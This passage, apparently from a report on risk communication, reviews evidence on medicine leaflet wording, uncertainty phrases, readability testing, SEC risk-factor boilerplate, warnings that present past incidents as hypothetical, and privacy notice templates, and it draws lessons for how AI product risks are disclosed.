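The large drop between "common" and "uncommon" suggests that readers sort the five words into two groups, likely and unlikely. The middle bands of the scale each cover about a tenfold range, but readers miss most of these distinctions. When described in these words, a 9% chance of nausea looks different to patients from a 0.9% chance, but 0.9% and 0.09% look nearly the same.

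Scales built on "likely" and "chance" did not help, as the survey answers fell into the same two groups. Respondents with degrees were more likely to overestimate "common" than those with no qualifications, and other studies have found overestimates among doctors, pharmacists and lawyers. The severity of the side effect made the most consistent difference. Respondents gave lower estimates for the same word when it described a seizure or difficulty breathing than when it described a headache or nausea.

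This evidence does not show whether buyers would overestimate or underestimate the danger of an AI product labelled "low risk", which would have to be tested on buyers. Patients misread "common" largely because the Commission uses it for rates that few people would call common in conversation, and "low" has no such technical meaning. The survey included "low chance" among its alternatives, and most people placed the words in that group somewhere between 0.1% and 10% for a mild side effect, a range that includes the chatbot's 1.5%. Unlike "common", "low risk" also invites a judgement about how bad the harm would be, and a buyer might just as easily read it as "safe" and underestimate the rate. The safer inference from the drug trials is that readers will supply their own numbers if the label lacks one, and that those numbers will vary a great deal.

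### Printing the word and the number together

The European Medicines Agency recommends printing both a frequency word and a number. A trial with 339 participants tested this for the cancer drug paclitaxel (Taxol). The trial's entry in a public register, ISRCTN's *Are people's perceived risks of medicine side effects affected by the words*, describes four versions of the information, each covering ten possible side effects. One version gave only a number ("may affect more than 1 in 10 people"), and another put a word before the same number ("Very common:"). The other two replaced "may" with "will".

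Yang and colleagues report that adding a frequency word to the numbers raised estimates for every side effect assessed, and four of the differences were statistically significant. Swapping "may" for "will" made no material difference. Peter Knapp, who worked on the trial, acknowledged in the University of York's *Judging the risk of medicine* (2015) that it was only a single study of one medicine, with participants recruited online. Other evidence is weaker. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* covers two studies that compared words and numbers together with numbers alone, one with mixed results and one with no effect, and two in which the combination did better than words alone.

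Putting a verbal label beside a number probably does some harm, but leaving out the number does much more. A tool that prints "low risk (1.5%)" would be clearly better than one that prints only "low risk", even if "1.5%" alone turned out to be better still.

The numbers in European leaflets can also mislead, because every one except the number for "very common" is the top of its band. A patient who reads that constipation "may affect up to 1 in 10 people" could reasonably think the risk is 10% when it is actually 2.5%. The European Medicines Agency dropped the lower limit because readers in user tests struggled with phrases such as "more than 1 in 100 but less than 1 in 10". The simplest fix is to give the drug's own rate. In a 134-person experiment on the cancer drug tamoxifen, people given exact frequencies made better estimates than those given bands for two of four side effects and for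 the overall chance of having any. But an exact figure can suggest more precision than the data support.

The Agency's draft of a new leaflet template, on which it consulted in 2025, still recommends a verbal term with each number, though a company may use another format if user testing supports it. The words break a long list into manageable groups, though numbered headings would do this just as well. Some patients are more comfortable with words, but that does not help much if a word suggests a risk fourteen times too high.

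How a number is framed can change what patients feel. In a double-blind trial described by Yang and colleagues, all participants took a placebo. Of those who read standard side-effect information, 54.5% attributed symptoms to the tablet, compared with 39.2% of those who read positively framed information. This effect is specific to medicine, because expecting a headache can help cause one, while a buyer's low expectations do not make a chatbot fail more often.

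### Standard phrases for uncertain evidence

A frequency word describes how often something happens but doesn't indicate how good the evidence is, and neither did the invented "low risk" label. Medical researchers describe the evidence with a separate set of standard phrases from GRADE, a widely used system for rating its certainty.

*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) reports two online trials of such phrases, one in the United States and one in Norway. The analysis included 995 people who did not regularly wear glasses. Each person read one of six summaries of a study on whether wearing glasses reduces the chance of catching COVID-19. The summaries described the uncertainty in GRADE phrases, in plain language or not at all, with or without a margin of error.

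One question was whether readers agreed that too little was known to be sure of the effect, and the correct answer was to agree. Holst and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the share of people who get it right divided by the share who get it wrong. An odds ratio compares these odds between two wordings, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the wording made no difference.

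| Wording, compared with no statement of uncertainty | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 2.05 | 1.17 to 3.57 |
| GRADE phrases | 1.34 | 0.79 to 2.28 |

Plain language helped. The GRADE result is inconclusive because its interval includes both no effect and an effect as large as the one for plain language. The trials therefore don't show that the GRADE phrases failed or that plain language works better.

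The effect of plain language also differed between the countries, which the combined figure doesn't show. In the American trial, the share of correct answers rose from 67% to 89%, an odds ratio of 3.86. In Norway it stayed at about 81%, perhaps because so many readers answered correctly without plain language.

These trials compare fixed phrases with each other, not templates with bespoke text. Holst and colleagues wrote both the plain and GRADE versions in advance, after trying out drafts on a handful of readers. A program could just as easily print "we are not very confident in this result" as "moderate uncertainty".

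The findings suggest that adding a confidence interval would not solve the problem for most readers. About 27% of those who saw the margin of error chose the correct interpretation, compared with 2% of those who did not. The margin also made the plain wording less effective. On a separate question about how sure we can be of the benefit, 37% of plain-language readers in the United States answered correctly without the margin and 28% with it. In Norway, the figures were 53% and 37%. More of the plain-language readers who saw the margin thought the evidence was very unsure, which overstated the doubt.

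General readers would probably have the same trouble with "95% confidence interval 0.7% to 3.2%" on the invented chatbot's label. The label should keep the interval because an expert needs it to check the label, but a general reader also needs the consequence in words, for example that the test was too small to show whether the rate is below 2%. A rule can choose that sentence by checking whether the interval contains the threshold.

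Readers in both countries rated the plain-language summaries as somewhat less helpful, even though they were clearer, possibly because an honest account of weak evidence is less satisfying to read. A developer who chose wording by asking users what they liked might therefore choose the wrong version.

### Testing a leaflet on readers

Since 2005, drug companies in Europe have had to test their leaflets on people before a new medicine can go on sale. *Performance-based readability testing of participant information for a Phase 3 IVF trial* describes the usual method. A tester asks potential users to find 12 to 15 pieces of information in the leaflet and show that they understand them. After each round of ten people, the company fixes the faults. The final version must go through two rounds of ten, and at least eight in every ten people must find and understand each item.

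Most AI disclosures get no comprehension test like this one, but 20 people is a small sample. If only 70% of patients can find and understand a particular warning, the leaflet would still reach 16 correct answers out of 20 about 24% of the time. A good leaflet can also fail by chance. At a true rate of 90%, it would pass on any one item about 96% of the time, but it would pass on all of 15 independent items only about half the time.

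Pelizzari (2024), in *The Challenges for EU User Testing Policies for Patient Information Leaflets*, adds that the samples often lack diversity, that companies may be biased when they test their own leaflets, and that there is no procedure for testing translations. The last gap is serious because most patients in the EU read a translation.

The European Commission's model leaflet, which regulators offered to the whole industry, did badly in such a test. Researchers gave it to 20 consumers and gave a matched group a version redesigned on the principles of information design. The model leaflet reached the threshold of 16 correct readers on only 3 of 15 key points. The redesign reached it on 8, but still failed on nearly half. With groups this small, the exact counts could easily have been different.

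In one study, readers of three leaflets that complied with European rules found only 75% of the topics they were looking for but understood about 90% of those they found, so they found and understood roughly 68% overall. Headings mattered more than wording in these leaflets, because perfect navigation would have raised that total to 90%, while perfectly clear sentences would have raised it only to 75%.

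Regulators fix the headings more firmly than any other part. European companies must follow a set sequence of headings and sub-headings. *How to Test Mandatory Text Templates* (Pander Maat, Lentz and Raynor, 2015) notes that critics had attacked this template several times but nobody had tested it with users. The study compared it with a revised set of headings, using 64 British and 64 Dutch readers. To separate the effect of the headings from that of the text beneath them, it used one pair of documents with bogus text and another with real text. With real text, readers found information more easily under the revised headings, and 68% of those with a preference chose them. The revision changed the grouping, order and wording of the headings together, so the experiment cannot show which change helped, but it does show that fixed fields need testing even when the writer is free to fill them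 in well.

### One label, tested on 710 people

In this literature, the best argument for fixed text comes from the label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted companies to sell naloxone without a prescription, so it wrote a model label itself and commissioned a study of whether people understood the label. The 710 participants included people who used opioids, their friends and families, and teenagers.

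*FDA initiative for drug facts label for over-the-counter naloxone* (Cohen, Mahoney and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of a study in which participants answered ordinary comprehension questions, then imagined using the product on a friend and talked through what they would do. Cohen told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that the interviewer used a checklist to record the steps, their order and any confusion.

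| Task | Participants who got it right |
|---|---|
| Recognise a suspected overdose | 95.8% |
| Give the first dose | 98.2% |
| Call emergency services immediately | 90.3% |
| Check, give the dose and call, as a full sequence | 81.1% |

Almost one person in five did not get through the whole sequence, although the score for each step was high. Multiplying the three scores gives about 85%, so small failures at each step account for most of the shortfall. FDA reviewers were concerned about the call to emergency services, which they considered clinically critical, according to Citeline's *FDA's OTC Naloxone Model Labels Confirmed In CONFER Study*. Averaging the steps would have given almost 95% and hidden the problem, much as an overall AI grade can hide a failure on weapons.

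A label for a non-prescription contraceptive pill had a similar fault. At least 95% of the 163 participants understood the label on each of 10 of its 11 main objectives. But only 89% understood that a previous blood clot ruled out the pill, and missing that warning is one of the mistakes most likely to hurt somebody. Yang and colleagues recommend that regulators name the essential messages in advance and set a separate pass mark for each, with higher marks for emergencies and dangerous uses than for storage instructions.

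No company could afford to test every sentence it writes on 710 people. The FDA could justify the cost for its model label because many products would use it, though companies still have to adapt the label and test their own version. Similarly, a sentence that a tool prints on thousands of reports could be tested on readers, while an explanation written for one finding in one system card almost never will be. Templated text has this advantage only if someone runs the test. The Commission's frequency words were equally reusable, but nobody tested them on patients until they were already in leaflets.

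### Drug facts boxes and overlong warnings

A good layout can also help readers choose between products. Drug facts boxes are short tables that give the numerical chances of benefit and harm with and without a drug. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009) tested them in two randomised trials and found that ordinary people could use the numbers to choose between two drugs. This is evidence that non-experts can use more than verbal descriptions of risk. The comparison depends on both drugs having comparable figures in the same places, which supports fixed fields more than fixed sentences.

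Drug Facts, the standard label on American non-prescription medicines, has a mixed record. In one controlled study, readers scanned it more easily than scrambled prose but no more easily than well-organised prose, and it did not improve recall or correct misconceptions. Templates protect readers from bad writing but may have few other benefits.

Drug information can still be poorly written when companies or pharmacies are free to write what they like. Researchers sent professional shoppers to 365 American pharmacies with prescriptions for two common drugs. Six percent of the shoppers received no written information. The other shoppers' leaflets met only about 60% of the criteria for usefulness on average, and at most 3% of the leaflets for either drug met 80% of the criteria.

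Length is also a problem in regulated text. The FDA requires Medication Guides for certain prescription drugs. In a study of 185 guides, the average length was 1,923 words, and the text needed the reading level of a 15- or 16-year-old. The researchers rated only one guide as suitable. When they tested 449 patients, average comprehension was 52.7%, and patients with low literacy scored almost 24 points lower than the others. Patients often do not notice the difficulty. In a national survey, 87% of the people who remembered receiving a guide rated it as average or easier to understand.

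Long lists are hard to use partly because they give every item equal prominence. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* cites the guide for aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, which lists nausea, vomiting, constipation, headache and other effects without their frequencies. A patient therefore cannot tell the common effects from those that affect fewer than one person in a hundred. Although every item may be accurate, the list doesn't show which risks deserve attention, and a company that adds another item to be safe makes the rest slightly harder to find.

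Critics call this overwarning, a term that Duke, Friedlin and Ryan used in their 2011 study of American drug labels. Later work supports part of the complaint. In its *Strategy for Medicines Information* (2016), the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, reports that people in user testing struggled to absorb very long texts without a summary, and that long lists of side effects with no account of the benefits left them with too negative a view of the medicine. In an online experiment with 1,119 adults, adding qualitative context to the information reduced participants' understanding of side effects. These findings show that long warnings confuse and sometimes alarm people. They don't show that readers who see too many warnings stop taking any of them seriously, which is the other common worry.

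European regulators have considered putting a short section of key information at the top of each leaflet. *Update on QRD template revision and 'Key information section' (KIS) survey* (Buch, 2025) reports that 413 of 561 respondents to the public consultation were in favour. Drug companies were more sceptical and cast 90 of the 133 votes against. About 78% of all respondents feared that people would read only the summary, although some thought this would be better than reading nothing. Experimental support for the section is limited. In an 80-person comparison, readers liked a headline section but did not find or understand information any better with it. In a later test with 20 people, nearly everyone used the section at the start, so it may help readers to orient themselves.

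There is better evidence for shortening the whole document. In a randomised study of 1,397 adults, readers of two different one-page designs understood the information better than readers of a four-page Medication Guide, but they were no better at applying it to a decision. Most of these studies measured only whether readers understood a risk, not whether they acted well on it.

Almost no studies have measured whether leaflets reduce harm to patients. Yang and colleagues have moderate confidence that better structure helps people find information and that frequency words inflate their sense of risk. They have low confidence in the evidence on comprehension and behaviour, and very low confidence in the evidence on safety. None of the studies they reviewed directly showed a fall in medication errors, hospital admissions or deaths. Leaflets may still affect safety, but an effect would be hard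 to detect. Medication errors are uncommon enough that a study would have to follow very large numbers of patients, and the leaflet would be only one influence on those patients, alongside their doctor's advice, the cost of the drug and how ill they felt.

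## Risk factors in company filings

Publicly traded American companies list their risks in the "Risk Factors" section of their annual reports. Like a Medication Guide, the section is usually long and gives most items the same prominence. It also serves as a legal defence, because a judge may read it to decide whether shareholders can sue over a forecast that turned out wrong. Wording that works well as a defence often tells investors little. Researchers can estimate how much this matters by comparing thousands of these sections and examining how share prices moved when companies published them.

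### What companies have to write

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began asking for risk warnings in 1964, when it advised sellers of speculative securities to summarise the main risks in a few short paragraphs. It required the warnings for all public offerings in 1982, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, and extended the rule to annual and quarterly reports in 2005. Paul Atkins, who now chairs the SEC, supported the 2005 rule as a commissioner. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he recalls that he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". The risk factors section is now one of the longest in the average annual report.

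The current rule requires companies to disclose the "material" factors that make an investment speculative or risky. Each risk must have its own descriptive heading, but the company otherwise chooses the wording. It doesn't have to say how likely a risk is or how much it would cost, so an investor gets less information than a patient whose medicine leaflet says roughly how common side effects are.

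The SEC has long discouraged warnings that any company could make, and it sometimes objects to one in writing. In 2009, the building-materials company Eagle Materials warned that economic conditions might affect the value of its pension assets. An SEC reviewer called the passage "too broad and generic" and asked why the risk was unique to the company.

In 2020, the SEC tried to shorten risk factor sections by changing the disclosure standard from the "most significant" risks to "material" ones. The National Law Review describes this change as a response to long and generic lists. A company with more than 15 pages of risk factors must now add a summary. Generic risks are still allowed, but they go at the end under "general risk factors", as Katten's *Recent cases clarify when risk disclosures trigger liability* explains.

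The amendment does not seem to have worked. According to Atkins, some companies may have cut their sections to under 15 pages, but many more kept the long version and added a summary at the front, and the sections of many large companies grew. The heading for general risks may still help readers skip them, if companies sort their risks honestly.

In May 2026, the SEC proposed letting most companies omit risk factors from their annual and quarterly reports. Its *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) would sort reporting companies into two main categories. Only the upper one, "large accelerated filers", would still have to include risk factors, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations*. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current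 form, puts the share of domestic companies that could omit them at about 81%.

Many of the exempt companies would probably keep writing risk factors, because the SEC's rule is only one of their reasons for doing so.

### Why lawyers prefer broad wording

The other reason companies disclose risks is the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which Congress passed in 1995. Its "safe harbour" protects a company whose forecast turns out wrong if "meaningful" cautionary statements accompanied the forecast and identified important risks. If a judge finds the warnings adequate, the claim usually ends early, without any inquiry into what the executives knew. Otherwise, the shareholders' lawyers may get to demand internal documents, which is expensive for the company even if it wins.

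The congressional report on the law said that boilerplate would not qualify, but Congress never defined "meaningful". *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) examines how judges have interpreted the term in more than 500 opinions published between 1996 and 2015. Judges who accepted a company's warnings most often said simply that the company had warned investors, while those who rejected them most often said that it had left out a material risk. One judge praised Motorola's risk factors for "extending beyond eight pages". Another accepted a company's text because it was "virtually identical" to language an appeals court had already approved.

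Under these standards, a careful lawyer will choose vaguer wording. A company that warns of losing "a key supplier" is covered whichever supplier fails, but if it names one supplier and loses another, it has omitted a risk.

The 2018 paper tests whether this caution helps companies. It compares judges' rulings on the warnings in 144 lawsuits with the text of 231 annual reports. It also examines 33,725 annual reports to see which companies received a letter from the SEC criticising their risk factors. For each feature, the table compares a section at the 25th percentile with one at the 75th.

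| Feature of the risk section | Chance that a judge calls it inadequate | Chance of a critical SEC letter |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer names and figures | 13.7% lower | No clear difference |
| More words | 7.6% lower | No clear difference |
| More phrases shared with the industry | No clear difference | About 0.5% lower |

Judges were more lenient toward vague risk factor sections, and SEC staff were slightly more lenient toward sections that resembled those of other companies in the industry. Both results conflict with official guidance. The SEC also pushes companies to write more. In a random sample of 200 of its letters, it asked for an additional risk factor in 57 and for the removal of an existing one in only 7.

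The evidence on judges comes from companies that shareholders had already sued, and companies with vague warnings may differ from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. The SEC effect is also small. But lawyers will favor broad wording if they believe it is safer, and the rulings give them good grounds to believe so. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told the researchers that the firm keeps a database of risk factors and SEC letters. The firm uses it, in effect, as a library of templates that have survived review, both to help clients draft their own text and to predict whether a draft will attract a letter.

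Vague wording can expose a company to lawsuits. In 2015, investors sued the furniture retailer Wayfair for failing to name its competitor Overstock in its warning about competition.

Atkins has suggested that the SEC or each company could publish a separate list of risks that apply to nearly every business, such as natural disasters and new laws, and that annual reports could refer to it. Readers who knew the list could then skip the boilerplate and go straight to the company's specific risks. But a list alone would probably fail as the 2020 summary did, because a company afraid of lawsuits would refer to the list and then repeat its contents anyway.

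His other idea, which addresses that fear, is that the SEC could rule that a company does not commit fraud by leaving out the effects of widely publicised events that are likely to affect most companies. But such events do not affect all companies equally, and under such a rule a manufacturer that imports everything from one country would have less reason to explain its unusual exposure to a trade war. Investors have other objections to new safe harbours. In Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*, the New York City Comptroller's Office argues that liability makes disclosures more reliable.

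### Counting names and numbers

Testing whether specific wording helps investors requires a way to measure specificity across thousands of documents. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) uses a named-entity recognition program to count the names of people, places and organisations, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, and divides the total by the length of the section. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" scores well, but replacing "our China business" with "one of our geographic segments" and "Microsoft" with "one supplier" reduces the score to zero.

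Hope and colleagues checked the measure against human judgement by asking accounting students to rate 95 risk sections for specificity. The students' ratings and the program's had a correlation of 0.51, so the program captures a good part of what people mean by "specific", but far from all of it.

The main analysis covers 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011, in which about five words per 100 were specific. In the three days around publication, companies' share prices moved by an average of 4%, up or down, beyond what the wider market would explain. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity, or about three more specific words per 100, went with an extra 0.08 percentage points of movement.

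That effect is very small, though Hope and colleagues took some care to show that it is real. Companies that write specific risk factors might simply be ones whose shares move more on any news, so the researchers tested whether each company's 2006 specificity score predicted market reactions in 2001 to 2004, before annual reports had to include the section. They found that it did not. The effect also appeared only among companies with no research spending, perhaps because companies with trade secrets to protect rarely say anything specific enough to matter.

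A second test used analysts at Morgan Stanley, who have to publish optimistic, central and pessimistic valuations of each company. Analysts who understand a company's risks should set the optimistic and pessimistic valuations further apart when its shares are harder to predict. In 627 cases, Hope and colleagues compared this gap with how wrong the central forecast turned out to be a year later. Wide gaps went with large errors for the fifth of companies with the most specific risk factors, but there was no clear relationship for the fifth with the least specific.

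This comes closer than the share prices to showing that readers make better judgements, but these readers were professionals at one bank. The companies also were not randomly assigned to write specific or vague text. Utilities, mining and transport companies had the most specific sections, and their businesses may be easier to understand for other reasons, although the analysis controls for industry.

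The two papers' findings also differ on which details matter. In Hope and colleagues' data, figures, especially sums of money and dates, drove the market reaction, while names had no clear effect. In the study of judges, favourable rulings were associated mainly with the absence of names. If both patterns hold, companies could give investors more figures with little added legal risk. But both results come from supplementary analyses, and nobody seems to have tested them together.

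Counting entities doesn't measure whether a detail is relevant or even true, so a section padded with office addresses would score well. Among the invented chatbot's three disclosures, the count would wrongly rank the template with its numbers first, because it contains several percentages. The bespoke version reports that five of the six failures came from long conversations, but it would probably score zero because it gives its figures as "one in eight" and "one in 360" and has no names, dates or percentages.

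The 2018 paper adds another measure, which counts sentences built from three-word phrases common in the industry. This comes closer to measuring boilerplate because it depends on whether other companies use the same wording. Its correlation with a lack of names and figures was only 0.22, so a company can be vague in its own words or put its own figures into an industry's standard sentence. Anyone measuring boilerplate in AI disclosures will need both measures.

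Experiments suggest that detail can also reassure investors. In *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures*, specific wording about the causes of a risk made people more willing to invest because it made the uncertainty feel more knowable, but the result was different when the text focused on consequences. *Fruitless effort?* found that nonprofessional investors judged a company more favourably when it described specifically how it managed its risks than when it said nothing about this. This reaction makes sense if the detail shows that managers understand the problem. But writing a detailed paragraph takes much less effort than reducing a risk, so a company could use specificity to look safer than it is.

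### Do the sections reflect real risks?

In *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014), Campbell, Chen and colleagues found that risk factors were not pure boilerplate. They counted risk-related words from a prepared list in filings from the early years of the 2005 rule. Companies facing greater risks disclosed more risk factors and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. A company with heavy debts, for example, wrote more about debt. The word counts also predicted how much a company's share price would swing in future, even after the researchers allowed for its past swings.

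Risk factor sections distinguish between companies to some extent, even when their individual sentences do not. A warning about rising interest rates might be equally true of a thousand companies, but a company that writes two pages about them is probably more exposed than one that writes a line. This information depends on companies choosing how much to write, so a program that prints one stock sentence for each risk removes it.

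Later research suggests that the sections have become less useful. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) examined annual reports from 1996 to 2013. Over that period, the median report roughly doubled in length, to nearly 50,000 words. Boilerplate and repetition increased, while specificity and readability fell. Of the 150 topics into which a program sorted the text, three accounted for virtually all the growth: risk factors, fair-value accounting and internal controls.

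They attribute most of the growth to new requirements from regulators. Atkins doubts that the SEC's rule made risk factors so long, since it discourages generic ones. Both can be partly right. The 2005 rule created the section in annual reports, and the fear of lawsuits gave companies a reason to keep adding to it. Even in the shorter period that Hope and colleagues studied, companies added specific words more slowly than they added words overall.

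Investors seem to have responded by paying less attention. *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, 2019) examined the part of each company's disclosure that investors could not have predicted from its circumstances, and found that the market reacted to it less after the financial crisis than before. One explanation is that companies had begun listing remote risks to protect themselves, so an extra warning no longer meant much. Since Hope and colleagues' data end in 2011, the benefits they found may be smaller today.

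### What an edit reveals

Companies rarely write the risk factors section from scratch. They reuse last year's text and change a few sentences, so the changes are informative. If a lawyer adds a clause to a paragraph that has stayed the same for six years, something has probably happened to prompt it.

In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) scored how similar American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 were to the same company's report from a year earlier. They then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares in the companies whose reports had changed least and betting against those whose reports had changed most. This strategy would have earned roughly 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points a month more than standard risk models predict. For changes to the risk factors alone, the figure rose to as much as 1.88 points a month, or over 22% a year.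 Changes also predicted lower profits and bankruptcies.

Share prices hardly moved when the companies published the altered reports, but they fell over the following months as the bad news came out in other ways. The paper's example is the medical company Baxter, which changed a good deal of the wording about regulators and its infusion pumps in its February 2010 annual report. Investors took little notice until that spring, when the FDA ordered a recall of the pumps.

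Investors probably could not have earned the 22% return in practice, because it ignores trading costs and comes from the most profitable version of the strategy. The data also stop in 2014. Comparing two documents has since become almost effortless, and many professional investors probably do it automatically. The study does establish that the information was in the public text and that most readers missed it.

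Readers are more likely to notice a change when it is pointed out. A company's quarterly reports only have to give material changes to the risk factors in its annual report, so a reader can see at once that something is new. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies with such updates had significantly lower returns around the filing date than companies without them. The market reacted within days, whereas the changes studied in *Lazy Prices* took months to affect prices. The papers use different samples and methods, so the comparison is not clean, but the prominence of the quarterly updates is a plausible reason for the difference.

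Fixed text makes it easier to see what has changed between filings, an advantage that bespoke writing can destroy. If a company rewrote every paragraph each year, a comparison would show changes everywhere, and readers couldn't tell a new risk from a change in wording. An AI developer would create the same problem by having a language model write a new disclosure from scratch for each release. It would be better to keep the wording until the facts change, and then mark what changed and explain why.

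### Warnings about things that have already happened

A company can mislead readers by reusing old text after the facts have changed. "A security breach could expose our users' data" is a fair warning from a company that has never had a serious breach. If the company repeats the sentence after discovering one, many readers will conclude that no serious breach has occurred, even though the sentence is still true.

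In the spring of 2018, Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had left private data open to outside developers for about three years. In its next two quarterly reports, Google's parent company, Alphabet, referred readers to the risk factors in its annual report and said there had been no material changes. A newspaper revealed the flaw that October. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let a shareholders' lawsuit against Alphabet go ahead, holding that a warning about a risk that "could" occur may mislead investors if the risk has already come about. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle the case.

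In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that improper access to user data could harm its business. By then, the company had known for about a year that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained and misused such data. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit revived a shareholders' lawsuit over the warning. Facebook argued that the misuse had not yet harmed its business when the report came out, so the risk it described was still in the future. The court rejected this argument because the company had presented the misuse itself as hypothetical.

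Both rulings came at an early stage, when judges must assume that the shareholders' allegations are true, so neither established that the company had committed fraud. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. The dismissal left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in force, sent the case back to the trial court, and left the law unsettled elsewhere. In a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, another appeals court had reasoned that risk factors describe what might happen in the future, so investors cannot rely on them for an account of the past.

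The SEC has applied the same principle to computer security. In October 2024, it charged four technology companies over their disclosures to investors about intrusions connected with the hacking of the software company SolarWinds. The SEC found that one of them, Unisys, had described such risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions, and Unisys paid a $4 million penalty. The SEC also found that another, Check Point, knew of an intrusion but had described the risk only in generic terms.

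Companies' defenders reasonably point out that risk factors exist to reduce liability, yet shareholders now search them for faults when the share price falls. The Bloomberg Law opinion piece *Risk factor disclosures should not create more risk for companies* argues that courts are wrong to find liability merely because a warning omits events that have already occurred. Taken to its limit, the Ninth Circuit's approach could force companies to attach a history of past incidents to every warning, which would make the sections even longer.

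Readers' assumptions affect whether "may" or "could" implies that an event hasn't happened yet. Readers know that large companies face attempted break-ins every day, so "hackers may attack our systems" doesn't suggest that no one has tried, but a major leak of private data is unusual enough that "could" does suggest it hasn't happened. A sensible rule would require companies to mention past events that would surprise a reader of the warning. Applying that rule takes judgement, and it is easier for companies to write that every risk "has occurred and may occur again". If they all do so, the phrase will become boilerplate too, and readers will again be unable to pick out the companies where something serious went wrong.

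Stock sentences about AI products can have this fault too. Suppose a tool prints "the model may produce harmful content" for every chatbot it tests. The tester has already seen the invented chatbot do so six times, but a reader can't tell that from "may". The tool could print "may" only when no attempt has produced harmful content, and otherwise report how many did.

### AI risks in annual reports

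Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Companies wrote most often about legal and competitive risks, such as new regulation or rivals with better technology. They also wrote increasingly about dangers to other people, including fraud and cyberattacks. The researchers found that many of the disclosures were generic or gave no details of what the company was doing about the risk.

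The Conference Board, a business research group, reported in *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025) that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The most common concern, at 38%, was damage to reputation.

Neither study shows that AI became six or ten times as risky for these companies. Many of them began using AI in this period, but they could also see competitors adding a paragraph about it and had good legal reasons to do the same. Investors learn less from each warning as more companies include one. Now that the share of large companies mentioning AI has risen from 12% to 72%, an investor learns more from a company that doesn't mention it than from one that does.

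What the company writes about AI therefore matters more than whether it mentions it. Compare two invented risk factors from an insurer:

> Our use of artificial intelligence may produce inaccurate results, which could harm our reputation.

> We use one outside supplier's model to sort claims. In a March 2026 audit, it sent 4% of them to the wrong team. Staff now check its decisions on claims above $10,000.

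The first would be true of almost any company that uses AI, and if the insurer kept it after the audit, it would also describe a known fault as only a possibility. The second lets an investor ask how much the errors cost and whether the supplier's other customers have the same problem. A lawyer would probably still prefer the first, or add a broad sentence to cover whatever the audit missed.

Investors will have fewer risk warnings to compare if the SEC adopts its May 2026 proposal and the companies it would exempt drop their risk factors. Companies that want legal protection for their forecasts would still need cautionary statements, but the safe harbour gives them no reason to make those statements specific.

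## Privacy notices and app privacy labels

In 2009, eight US federal agencies published a standard privacy notice and promised that banks using it would satisfy the law's disclosure requirements (*Final Model Privacy Form Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act*, Federal Register, 2009). A bank may still write its own notice, but it then has to work out for itself whether the notice complies. Securities law, by contrast, doesn't prescribe any wording, and it protects a company's forecasts if a judge finds its warnings "meaningful".

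The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial institutions to tell customers how they share personal information and which kinds of sharing customers can refuse, or "opt out" of. Federal agencies wrote sample clauses for these notices, and banks used them extensively. A 2009 rule withdrew the clauses after a transition period, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Agencies Release Model Privacy Notice* (2009). The agencies replaced them with another template, after paying for a test of both.

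### Testing a table against prose

The main part of the form is a table of up to seven reasons for sharing information, such as "joint marketing with other financial companies", worded the same way for every bank. Beside each reason, the bank states whether it shares information for that reason and whether the customer can limit the sharing. The consultants who designed the form wrote in their report for OTS (2006), one of the banking regulators, that they avoided provocative words that might push readers toward a decision.

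Levy and Hastak (2008), in *Consumer Comprehension of Financial Privacy Notices*, tested a version of the form on 1,032 adults in shopping malls. Of the study's three fictional banks, Mars shared the least information, Mercury shared more and Neptune shared the most. Each participant saw notices in only one of four styles, compared two banks, chose one and explained the choice, then did the same with a second pair.

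| Style of notice | Chose the bank that shared less, for a true reason (first pair) | Score on what banks would still share after every opt-out | Ways to contact the bank correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| New form with table | 40.6% | −0.1 | 58.2% |
| New form with a bulleted list instead | 21.1% | −0.6 | 59.4% |
| Typical bank notice of the time | 12.0% | −1.0 | 63.4% |
| Old sample clauses | 25.9% | −0.5 | 76.3% |

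The scores run from −2 (every answer wrong) to 2 (every answer right), and "don't know" counts as zero.

The table helped people choose. Levy and Hastak think this was because it listed every kind of sharing that banks can do, so readers could see which kinds their bank did not do. But the bulleted version gave the same information and did only about half as well, so the layout must also have mattered.

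The old clauses were better for looking up a simple fact, probably because they were usually less than half as long as the new form. The new form also did badly when interviewers asked which bank let customers "limit or opt out of" sharing. Its designers had omitted the term "opt out", and some readers seem to have taken the question to mean "which bank shares less?"

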